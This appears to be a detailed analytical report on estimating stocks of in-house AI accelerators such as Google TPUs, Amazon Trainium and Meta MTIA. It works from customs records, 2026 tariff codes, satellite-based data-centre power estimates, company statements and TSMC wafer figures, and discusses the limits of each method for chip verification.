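Customs data are less reliable when one country fails to record a trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. An estimate based only on Malaysian records would count those servers as still in Malaysia. Chinese records would place them in China, but only if the importer declared them.

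### How many chips a dollar of imports represents

The value on a customs entry depends on who sold the goods and how much equipment came with the chip. Suppose an importer declares $1 billion of seventh-generation TPUs. The table uses the production cost, Google's estimated price and the price of Anthropic's complete racks from the previous section.

| What the declared value reflects | Value per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
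|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $5,050 | 198,000 | 455,000 |
| Google's price from Broadcom | $12,000 | 83,000 | 192,000 |
| Complete racks | $25,000 | 40,000 | 92,000 |

The first row is hypothetical for a TPU, because Google buys from Broadcom at a markup. It is closer to Amazon's position, since Amazon pays less margin to outside designers. When one part of a company ships to another, the declared value is a transfer price, which the company sets and customs can challenge. American customs law requires importers to include the value of components they supplied to the assembler, but not the value of design work done in the United States. Much of the cost of designing an American in-house chip can therefore be missing from its declared value.

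In-house chips also cost less per unit of computing power than the merchant chips imported under the same codes, partly because Nvidia's prices include a large profit. At $12,000, a TPU v7 costs about $5,200 per H100-equivalent. An analyst who divides all imports by Nvidia's price per H100-equivalent will undercount TPUs. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, so a change in the prices of these parts can look like a change in the number of accelerators.

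Subtracting Nvidia's sales from total imports wouldn't give a usable count of what remains. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 930,000 TPUs in that period. If all of them were v7s and went to the United States, they would be worth about $11 billion as chips or $23 billion in complete racks. A 10% error in estimating the value of all the other imported equipment would be about $12 billion to $13 billion, more than the $11 billion value of the TPUs as chips.

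### Chips made and used in one country

Trade data don't include chips that stay in the country where they were made, so Epoch AI has to add Chinese production separately. Its figure of about 10% for China is based partly on estimates of factory output, which are disputed.

The United States could develop a similar gap. According to *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register, the country "fully manufactures" about 10% of its chips. That figure covers all chips, and the share for AI accelerators is probably much lower.

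TSMC makes advanced wafers in Arizona. If the dies go to Taiwan for packaging, the finished chips return through American customs, so trade data still include them. TSMC and the packaging company Amkor plan packaging plants in Arizona. Once those plants can handle accelerators, a chip could go from wafer to data centre without leaving the country, and the memory mounted beside it might be the only part to cross the border.

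Moving server assembly to the United States could lower the Federal Reserve's measure of AI imports even if the country received just as many accelerators. TrendForce reports that a new American factory owned by Wistron, which builds Nvidia systems, now assembles and tests individual boards. If chips arrive there unmounted, they will probably enter under heading 8542, for integrated circuits, which the Federal Reserve's three codes leave out.

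### What the 2026 chip tariff added

The January 2026 proclamation put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and on products that contain them. *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, guidance from US Customs and Border Protection, lists nine new codes for the tariff, 9903.79.01 to 9903.79.09. Importers using the three ordinary computer codes must now declare whether the tariff applies.

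The answer depends partly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The tariff covers two ranges:

- a score between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a score between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

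These ranges fit Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, concludes that the government was targeting chips that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

The main in-house chips fall outside both ranges. Amazon's figure for the 144-chip system implies that a Trainium3 performs about 2,514 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 20,100. Its memory bandwidth is 4,900 gigabytes per second, according to *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* (Tom's Hardware). The chip is too fast for the first range and slightly too slow for the second. A Trainium2 scores only about 10,500, and a TPU v7 scores about 36,000.

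Importers therefore have to put all of these chips under 9903.79.02, the code for goods that don't meet the technical limits, which also covers ordinary servers and computer parts. The new codes come close to identifying H200s and MI325Xs, but they don't distinguish TPUs from circuit boards for office computers.

Another code, 9903.79.03, exempts chips for American data centres, but only if they fall within one of the two ranges and the site needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so it doesn't record everything that goes into data centres. White & Case also notes that the instructions don't explain how importers should prove the intended use. Under the guidance, importers don't have to report the number of accelerators, even for an H200, and they report the value under the ordinary computer code.

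A broader tariff could change both the declarations and the values. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government was due to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026 but had not published a review by late August. By October, CCIA was citing reports that officials were developing a second phase that would cover data-centre servers. A 25% duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $36 billion. Importers who now pay no duty on these goods would have a strong reason to declare lower values, and an analyst who converted those values at the old prices would count too few chips.

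## Company statements and data-centre counts for Amazon and Meta

Amazon's spending is a poor guide to how many Trainium chips it has. Epoch AI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so a million more or fewer chips would change Amazon's spending by about $4 billion. Amazon spent about $215 billion on property and equipment over 2024 and 2025 (Amazon, 2026), and nobody outside the company would notice a difference of that size. Analysts have relied instead on statements by Amazon's managers and overhead images of its data centres.

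Trainium2 is a rare case where an estimate based on data-centre evidence can be checked against a company's own figure. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from such evidence that Amazon had about 2.5 million of the chips. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was almost 80% too high, and in March Epoch AI replaced it with Amazon's figure.

### How power and cooling become a chip count

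Analysts start with a building's IT power, which is the most electricity its computing equipment can draw, leaving out cooling and lighting. They then divide by the power needed for each chip and its share of the equipment around it. Epoch AI uses this formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI accounts for both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia system. It estimates that a Trainium2 uses 871 watts including both overheads, which implies about 500 watts for the chip itself. Amazon has not published specifications for the chip's power use.

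Cooling equipment is often the best evidence of IT power, because the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The IT power then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

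One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the building a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

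Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans or chillers outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them. Analysts instead use the air-quality permits for backup diesel generators, which list the number of generators and the power of each. Companies often install enough generators to carry a data centre's full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than that.

Electricity use is a weaker substitute. Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so dividing average use by the power per chip would miss 20 to 40% of the chips. Using a site's total capacity would overcount them, because cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the IT power.

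### Two Amazon sites

Amazon's largest Trainium2 site is at New Carlisle, Indiana. It is part of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses satellite images and permits to track each building at the site.

Epoch AI counted the first seven buildings as operational in June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. It estimated their power at 398 megawatts, enough for about 457,000 Trainium2s at 871 watts each. In October, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said about 500,000 were running in Indiana, which fits the estimate fairly well.

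By late December, four more buildings had had roofs for over seven months, and their generators looked complete. Counting them as operational brought the site to 626 megawatts, or about 719,000 chips. Epoch AI's model of the whole Trainium2 fleet uses 714,000. Each building adds about 65,000 chips, so the total depends on which buildings are assumed to be running. Satellite images can't show whether the racks inside are full. If the four buildings opened in January, the count for the end of 2025 is more than 250,000 too high.

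Epoch AI found the second site, in Madison County, Mississippi, by searching satellite images for buildings like those in New Carlisle, Indiana, after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in the area. It estimated that the site held 320,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 190,000 to 540,000. Some of the chips there could be Nvidia's, because Amazon also owns many Nvidia chips and has confirmed the chip type only at New Carlisle.

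It is unclear whether Amazon's figure for Project Rainier covers one site or several. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes nearly 500,000 chips spread across several American data centres, whereas the AWS chief placed about that number in Indiana alone. Epoch AI notes that Amazon often uses the project's name specifically for its site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The chief's mention of Indiana makes the single-site reading more likely. If the figure covers other sites too, Epoch AI has assigned too many chips to each building.

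### From two sites to the whole fleet

The two sites together gave 1.03 million Trainium2s. To estimate how many existed anywhere, Epoch AI divided by two assumed shares:

All Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

Epoch AI assumed 70 to 85% for the first share. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its year-end level. Epoch AI assumed 60 to 90% for the second share, which it calls a rough guess. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did for its own services.

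With the midpoint of both shares, the formula gives 1.78 million. Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 1.9 million and a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the lower end of that interval. Epoch AI published this version after Amazon's announcement, so this is weaker evidence for the method than a successful prediction would be.

The table shows how far each assumption moves the total when the others stay at their central values.

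| Assumption | Range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 500,000–1 million | 1.41–2.27 million |
| Chips at Madison | 190,000–540,000 | 1.56–2.16 million |
| The sites' share of Anthropic's chips | 85–70% | 1.62–1.97 million |
| Anthropic's share of all chips | 90–60% | 1.48–2.22 million |

Most of the error in the original 2.5 million probably came from the assumed shares. With these site counts, a total of 2.5 million puts only 41% of all Trainium2s at the two sites, whereas Amazon's total puts 74% there. Lower site counts could hardly explain the difference, because 41% of Amazon's 1.4 million is only about 580,000 chips for both sites, and about 500,000 were already running in Indiana in October. Epoch AI had therefore assumed far too many chips in places it hadn't examined.

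The site counts may also have been too high, or at least too early. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025. Its revised delivery timeline, based on Amazon's total, gives the same number for the whole company by then. Both estimates can be right only if every chip delivered was already running at one of the two sites.

Later evidence makes it less certain that Anthropic's share is the source of the error, though it is the obvious candidate because it began as a guess and has a wide range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a figure from an OpenAI memo of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was Trainium2, and all 1.4 million Trainium2s needed 1.2 gigawatts, Anthropic used about 58% of them. A share that low would have raised the original model's total.

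The figures can still fit if Anthropic used only New Carlisle. Suppose that site held 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and Anthropic used 60% of the total:

714,000 ÷ (0.85 × 0.60) = 1.4 million

The mistake in the original model would then have been to treat Madison's chips as Anthropic's and scale up their number to allow for other users, when the chips already belonged to those users. But if Anthropic used both sites, shares of 85% and 87% also give 1.4 million, so we can't tell from Amazon's total which explanation is right. What counts as Anthropic's share is also uncertain, because Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, and analysts have to decide whether the chips used for that are Amazon's or Anthropic's.

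### What "landed" means

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company had "landed over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. "Landed" could mean that they had been delivered or that they were working. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* changed the word to "deployed", which hides the ambiguity.

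A delivered chip may still be in a warehouse. Workers have to install it in a rack, connect it to power and cooling, and test it before customers can use it. Some delivered chips are kept as spares, and some fail. Inspectors comparing an inventory with production records need to count all of these chips, but an analyst estimating how much AI work a company can do needs to count only those that are running.

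The difference between chips sold and chips in operation can be large when a fleet is growing quickly. Assuming a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a sale and a working chip, Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of Google's AI computing power and 74% of Meta's was operational at the end of 2025.

With a one-quarter delay, about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips would have been working at the end of the year. Epoch AI's counts for the two sites add up to 1.03 million, which would leave almost none for Amazon's other data centres. So if "landed" means delivered, the site counts are probably too high. They fit more easily if "landed" means operational, and Amazon's comment that the chips were "fully subscribed", meaning that customers had taken all the capacity, suggests that it does.

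The date is also uncertain. Amazon put the figure among its business highlights rather than in the accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 December, so it probably counts chips as of early February. Using it for the end of 2025 would therefore include any chips that arrived in January. If the figure covers only working chips, it would also leave out some that had been delivered. Epoch AI still uses 1.4 million for deliveries through 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

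### Amazon's older chips

Amazon's total for Trainium2 leaves out its first Trainium and its Inferentia chips, and estimates of those differ by a factor of five. A SemiAnalysis chart suggests that Amazon produced about 200,000 of these older chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips that year. If about 300,000 were Trainium2s, roughly a million were older models. But Omdia did not publish a breakdown, so it may have counted more Trainium2s and fewer older chips.

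The disagreement matters much less for computing power, since each older chip has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed. The table adds each estimate to Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s.

| Older chips | All Amazon chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.6 million | about 960,000 |
| 1 million | 2.4 million | about 1.12 million |

The higher estimate adds only about 16% to the computing power, but it adds 50% to the number of chips, so an inspector who had to find every chip would have 800,000 more to find.

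### Trainium3 and later statements

Amazon has given no comparable number for Trainium3. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) announced general availability in December 2025, but Jassy's 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders says the chip only started shipping at the start of 2026. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* also reports that the company expected larger volumes only in early 2026. Treating the launch announcement as the start of large deliveries would therefore have overcounted chips for 2025.

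In February, Amazon said that Trainium3 was running customers' work and that nearly all of its supply would be committed by the middle of the year. Customers can commit to chips that nobody has made yet, so this is better evidence of demand than of production. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its total, although an early forecast based on packaging allocations suggested 180,000 in 2025.

In the highlights of its second-quarter results, published on 30 July, Amazon (2026) said that its chips business had passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion and that Anthropic and OpenAI had made "multi-gigawatt" commitments to Trainium. The highlights did not include a chip count.

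Amazon's chip revenue is hard to convert into a chip count because Amazon mostly rents these chips out, and the business also includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor. In February, Amazon said Trainium and Graviton together were generating revenue at an annual rate of over $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent for rented computing power in 2024. At that price, even if all $10 billion came from Trainium, it would rent only about 890,000 Trainium2s for a year, while Amazon had 1.4 million. Amazon probably charged less for Trainium, used some chips itself or had not yet put them all into service, and each explanation implies a different count.

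The power commitments are no easier to convert into chip counts. A gigawatt of IT power would supply about 1.15 million Trainium2s or, using the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for New Carlisle's later buildings, about 820,000 Trainium3s. If Amazon meant total power, including cooling, either number would fall by about a sixth. Amazon doesn't say in the highlights when the power will be available or which generation of chip it will supply.

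The February figure helps analysts check later satellite counts. By March 2026, Epoch AI counted 16 buildings operating at New Carlisle, with computing power equal to about 1.05 million Trainium2s. Adding Madison's 320,000 brings the two sites to 1.37 million, almost as many as Amazon had received across all its sites a few weeks earlier. Either Amazon kept receiving Trainium2s, or some of the buildings were partly empty or held other chips.

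### Buildings with more than one kind of chip

Power alone can't identify the chips in New Carlisle's newest buildings. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 17 and 18 began operating in October 2026, adding 127 megawatts. That could supply about 146,000 Trainium2s, equivalent to 96,000 H100s, or about 104,000 Trainium3s, equivalent to 132,000 H100s. Epoch AI added 132,000 H100 equivalents, which suggests that it assumed Trainium3s, though its description of the site mentions only Trainium2s.

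If a building holds both models, any combination between those extremes could use the same power, so an analyst also needs delivery records or an inspection to work out how many of each there are. Operators can also replace older chips with newer ones without any change visible from outside.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a harder case, with four generations of TPU at one site. The site has 237 megawatts of IT power and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. If the existing chips stay, the added capacity would provide about 4,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than five times the current figure.

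When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are in a building, it infers the type from what the owner bought about a quarter earlier. For a Google site opening in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mixture of v6e and v7 TPUs. It takes the purchase figures from its own sales and ownership estimates, so an error in the TPU sales model can carry over into the data-centre count, and the two counts may then agree because they share that error.

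Many chips are also in buildings that Epoch AI has not examined. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing power in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The database may miss many sites smaller than 100 megawatts, and a 100-megawatt site could hold about 115,000 Trainium2s. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report on Huawei's Horinger site in China.

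### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta designs its MTIA accelerators with Broadcom. In March 2026, it said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Epoch AI thinks most were the older MTIA 100 and 200, because Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300.

Meta's payments to Broadcom make the statement plausible. Meta paid Broadcom $987 million in 2024, enough to buy about 366,000 chips at $2,700 each, the price of Google's small TPU v5e. The price of an MTIA chip isn't public, and some of the money may have gone on other products, so this estimate can't narrow the range.

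If each of the older chips had a tenth of an H100's computing power, 200,000 to 900,000 of them would equal 20,000 to 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and AMD at the end of 2025, so even the high figure would add only about 4%. Meta's statement is therefore precise enough for a rough estimate of its computing power, but not for a count of its chips. It also doesn't break the chips down by model, so analysts can't use it to track the move to the stronger MTIA 300.

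Amazon and Meta had reason to make these numbers sound large because both were trying to show that their chip programmes were succeeding. Under an agreement that limited how many chips a company could hold, the company would have reason to report fewer. Inspectors would then need at least a total for each chip model on a fixed date, with delivered and working chips listed separately.

Microsoft has released too little information about its Maia accelerators for even a rough count. Epoch AI reports only that the company has deployed them to some degree. In late 2025, The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported that only Google and Amazon had widely deployed their own AI training chips, and that Microsoft was still working on Maia.

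## Counting chips from wafer production

Microsoft discloses little about Maia, but a foundry had to make every Maia chip on a silicon wafer, as with every TPU and Trainium. If outsiders knew how many wafers a foundry had made of each design, they could count in-house chips without relying on the companies that own them. Foundries have this information, but the figures they publish are much less specific.

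### What TSMC publishes

"Wafer production" can mean several things. A wafer start is a disc entering the factory, and a finished wafer has completed every step, usually months later. Capacity is the number of wafers the factory could make. Wafer revenue is what customers paid for the wafers they received.

| Quantity | TSMC's published figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts | not in its quarterly reports |
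| Finished wafers shipped | 15.0 million |
| Capacity | more than 17 million |
| Share of wafer revenue, by process generation | 24% from 3 nm, 36% from 5 nm, 40% from older generations |

The wafer counts are in 12-inch equivalents, which count smaller wafers in proportion to their area. A process generation is a manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) process. The main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use the 3 nm and 5 nm process families.

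TSMC's quarterly management report gives wafer shipments only as a total for all process generations. It breaks down revenue by generation but doesn't name customers or products. An analyst who wants to know how many 5 nm wafers TSMC made therefore has to estimate the number from revenue.

Capacity is a poor substitute for output. TSMC shipped at least 12% fewer wafers in 2025 than it could have made. An old estimate of a factory's 5 nm capacity may also no longer hold, because TSMC was converting 5 nm capacity to 3 nm where necessary, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

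### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the revenue from each generation by an estimated price per wafer:

Wafers = TSMC's wafer revenue × the generation's share ÷ price per wafer

In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm revenue was $8.01 billion, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Revenue from the 5 nm family was $10.08 billion, which is 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each.

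TSMC's percentages are shares of wafer revenue, which excludes income from services such as packaging. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers made up about 85% of the company's total revenue that quarter. Applying the 3 nm share to all $33.7 billion would give 472,000 wafers, which is 18% too many.

Epoch AI estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs between $17,000 and $22,000, which gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers for that quarter. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. For all of 2025, SemiAnalysis's total for 3 nm was about 1.19 million wafers and Epoch AI's was 1.28 million, 8% higher. Epoch AI suggests that its assumption of a fixed price may explain the difference, because the real average price changes with the mix of customers and versions of the process.

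Epoch AI's figures add up to 3.45 million TSMC wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. These were only 23% of the wafers TSMC shipped but brought in 60% of its wafer revenue. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC made 90% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which puts world supply at 3.83 million. Its range for that share is 85 to 95%, and this uncertainty alone gives a world supply of between 3.63 million and 4.05 million.

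Epoch AI's table stops at the end of 2025, and price changes can distort estimates for later quarters. TSMC had $46.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and shipped 4.476 million wafers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), and about a third of the revenue came from 3 nm. If wafers still accounted for 85% of revenue and a 3 nm wafer still cost $20,000, TSMC shipped roughly 650,000 3 nm wafers, over 60% more than in late 2025. But its average revenue per wafer, across all generations, had risen by more than a fifth. Some of that rise came from selling a larger share of expensive wafers, and some may have come from higher prices, which would make the estimate of 650,000 too high.

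The price of a 2 nm wafer is also unknown. TSMC (2026) reported that the 2 nm process brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8% in the third. Epoch AI's table doesn't cover 2 nm, so it would miss any accelerators that move to that process.

### From chips to wafers

Analysts can convert a number of chips into wafers with this formula:

Wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

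The chips' worth of dies per wafer is the number of dies on the wafer divided by the number in each chip. Die yield is the share of dies that pass testing. Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after the factory joins the dies to the memory. The formula includes it because a failed package usually wastes good dies.

Amazon's Trainium2 is a useful example because Amazon has given a total of 1.4 million chips. Each chip has two compute dies and four stacks of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS building ExaFLOPS-class supercomputer for AI with hundreds of thousands Trainium2 processors* describes the same arrangement. The package also contains two passive pieces of silicon for structural support. An analyst who mistook these for compute dies would double the estimated number of advanced wafers.

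The area of each compute die is less certain. The calculation here assumes 600 square millimetres, which is not Amazon's figure. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

Dies per wafer ≈ (π × d² ÷ 4A) − (π × d ÷ √(2A))

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer in millimetres, and A is the area of a die in square millimetres. The first term divides the usable area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI excludes a 3-millimetre rim from a 300-millimetre wafer, which leaves a diameter of 294 millimetres. The formula then gives 113 − 27 = 86 dies, enough for 43 Trainium2s.

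For advanced processes, Epoch AI gives typical die yields of 50 to 85%. It puts packaging yields at 95 to 99% for the type of packaging that Trainium uses. With 70% and 97%, the result is:

1.4 million ÷ (43 × 0.70 × 0.97) ≈ 48,000 wafers

The table repeats the calculation for other yields and die sizes. The low case uses yields of 50% and 95%, and the high case uses 85% and 99%.

| Area of each compute die | Trainium2s' worth per wafer | Wafers at low yields | Wafers at middle yields | Wafers at high yields |
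|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 53 | 56,000 | 39,000 | 31,000 |
| 600 mm² | 43 | 69,000 | 48,000 | 39,000 |
| 800 mm² | 30.5 | 97,000 | 68,000 | 55,000 |

The largest result is about three times the smallest. Errors in die size and yield can also add up, because a larger die has more area for defects and so tends to have a lower yield. If Trainium2's dies are larger than 600 square millimetres, each wafer holds fewer of them and a smaller share probably work. Packaging yield matters much less, since varying it across its whole range changes the result by only about 4%.

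An inventory requires the reverse calculation, from wafers to chips. If we knew that Amazon had received 48,000 wafers of 600-square-millimetre dies but didn't know the yields, we could say only that they produced between 980,000 and 1.74 million Trainium2s. Estimates are harder still for SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, because analysts disagree about both its yields and its capacity.

### From finished wafer to shipped chip

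For Nvidia GPUs, Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting up a finished wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. In its model, it assumes ten weeks between a finished wafer and a shipped accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14.

A quarter has 13 weeks. Chips shipped in the first ten weeks came from wafers finished in the previous quarter, and chips shipped in the last three came from wafers finished in the same quarter. If a company ships chips at a steady rate, 10/13 of each quarter's chips therefore came from the previous quarter's wafers, and this is the share Epoch AI uses.

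It estimates that Amazon received 335,000 Trainium2s in the fourth quarter of 2025 and, by extending the trend, 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026. The chips made from wafers finished in the fourth quarter were then:

(335,000 × 3/13) + (390,000 × 10/13) ≈ 377,000

This is 13% more than Amazon received that quarter. While a programme is growing, the silicon finished in a period will exceed the chips delivered in it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

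On the same assumptions, wafers finished by the end of 2025 held enough silicon for about 300,000 more Trainium2s that had not yet reached Amazon as chips, equal to more than a fifth of Amazon's announced total. A baseline inventory that counted only delivered chips would leave this silicon out, and inspectors would later find about 300,000 extra chips made from wafers finished before the starting date.

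The delay could also be much longer than ten weeks. A company can keep a die bank, a stock of finished dies that it hasn't yet packaged, and package them at any time. Finished chips can also remain unsold. Nvidia wrote off stock equivalent to an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a model for the Chinese market, after American export restrictions in April 2025. It also reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of that year. All of these chips had used wafers without appearing in sales.

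Epoch AI adds unsold chips like these to its production estimates for Nvidia and AMD. It can't do this for Google and Amazon, whose partners hold the unfinished chips, so it thinks it probably understates how much silicon and memory the two companies use.

### Estimated use against total supply

Epoch AI combines these calculations in a model of chip components, which estimates how much of the world's supply the four largest American designers use. The model takes the number of each chip sold per quarter, adds unsold stock where it can, and moves the total back in time to allow for the manufacturing delay. It then uses the formula above to convert chips into wafers and subtracts those wafers from world supply. The residual, labeled "Other", is the supply that the model hasn't traced to any of the four designers.

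The four companies used about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025 according to the model's documentation, but about 12% according to another Epoch AI page. The difference comes mostly from the supply figures, because the two shares imply similar numbers of wafers used. The documentation's share is 10% of 3.83 million wafers, or 383,000. The other page uses a delay of 16 weeks, so it compares the year's chips with wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Output was lower then, at 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, and 12% of that is 384,000 to 420,000. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a third figure for the delay, 12 weeks.

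Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the institute's sales estimates as one of the model's purposes. Comparing the model's results with other analysts' estimates can help if those analysts have separate sources. But comparing them with the total wafer supply is a very weak check, because the model calculates wafer use from the same sales estimates. If Epoch AI counted too many Trainium2s, the model would show Amazon using more wafers. The comparison would reveal a mistake only if the estimated use exceeded the supply, which would require the four companies' combined sales estimates to be about ten times too high.

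Checking a chip estimate against the wafer total can miss a large error. Epoch AI's discarded estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s exceeded Amazon's figure by 1.1 million. At the middle yields and a die size of 600 square millimetres, those extra chips would have needed about 38,000 wafers, only 1% of the world's supply in 2025.

TSMC's accounts are a more independent check. On its January 2026 call, TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of its revenue in 2025. If that means 17 to 19%, they brought in $20.8 billion to $23.3 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the four designers spent $7.0 billion on processor wafers and $8.3 billion on TSMC's packaging, or $15.3 billion in all. That leaves $5.5 billion to $8 billion unexplained.

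Companies outside the model, such as Meta and Microsoft, account for some of the gap. TSMC may also count products that Epoch AI leaves out, or charge more than Epoch AI assumes. If these don't explain the rest, the model is missing chips. If the whole gap came from accelerator wafers, accelerators would make up 20 to 24% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm revenue, compared with 11% for the four designers in the model. The gap is too large to ignore, but a single rounded percentage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

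The residual is the model's main addition to the sales estimates. It could in principle reveal unreported chips, but for processor wafers it covers about 90% of supply, or roughly 3.4 million wafers in 2025. Epoch AI lists Apple and Qualcomm, which design smartphone chips, among the companies whose wafers it includes. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined. A hidden accelerator programme would go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of phone processors.

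Epoch AI also warns that a residual can contain unused capacity. This is less of a problem for processor wafers, because Epoch AI bases that supply figure on revenue from wafers that TSMC shipped. Almost all of the wafers in that residual were therefore made and used in some product. The residual is smaller and more useful for packaging and memory, because AI chips use most of the supply of both.

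### How many chips one per cent would make

One per cent of the 2025 supply is about 38,000 wafers. The table shows how many accelerators could come from these wafers at the same low, middle and high yields as before. The second row is for a chip with one 800 mm² die, close to the size of an Nvidia H100's.

| Chips made from 38,000 wafers | Low yields | Middle yields | High yields |
|---|---|---|---|
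| Trainium2 (two dies of 600 mm²) | 780,000 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Chip with one die of 800 mm² | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |

If each chip in the second row were as powerful as an H100, even the low figure would roughly match everything Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The middle figure for Trainium2 is equivalent to about 740,000 H100s.

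Nobody can measure the wafer supply to within 1% from public data. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates for 3 nm alone differ by about 93,000 wafers over the year, more than twice the amount in the table. The uncertainty about TSMC's share of world production amounts to more than 400,000 wafers, more than all four AI designers used. An unreported programme of a million accelerators could therefore use fewer wafers than the error in the total. It would still need packaging and, for most designs, high-bandwidth memory, which are both harder to obtain unnoticed.

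### What the foundry's own records contain

TSMC doesn't have to estimate any of this for its own factories. According to its annual report, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and it had to track which wafers were for which product to deliver the right ones to each customer.

A foundry prints each chip design with its own mask set, a series of plates that carry the patterns for the chip's layers. Wafers move through the factory in batches called lots. If the foundry records which mask set it used on each lot, it knows which product the lot contains. For example, a wafer made entirely with the masks for Trainium2's compute die can't contain phone processors.

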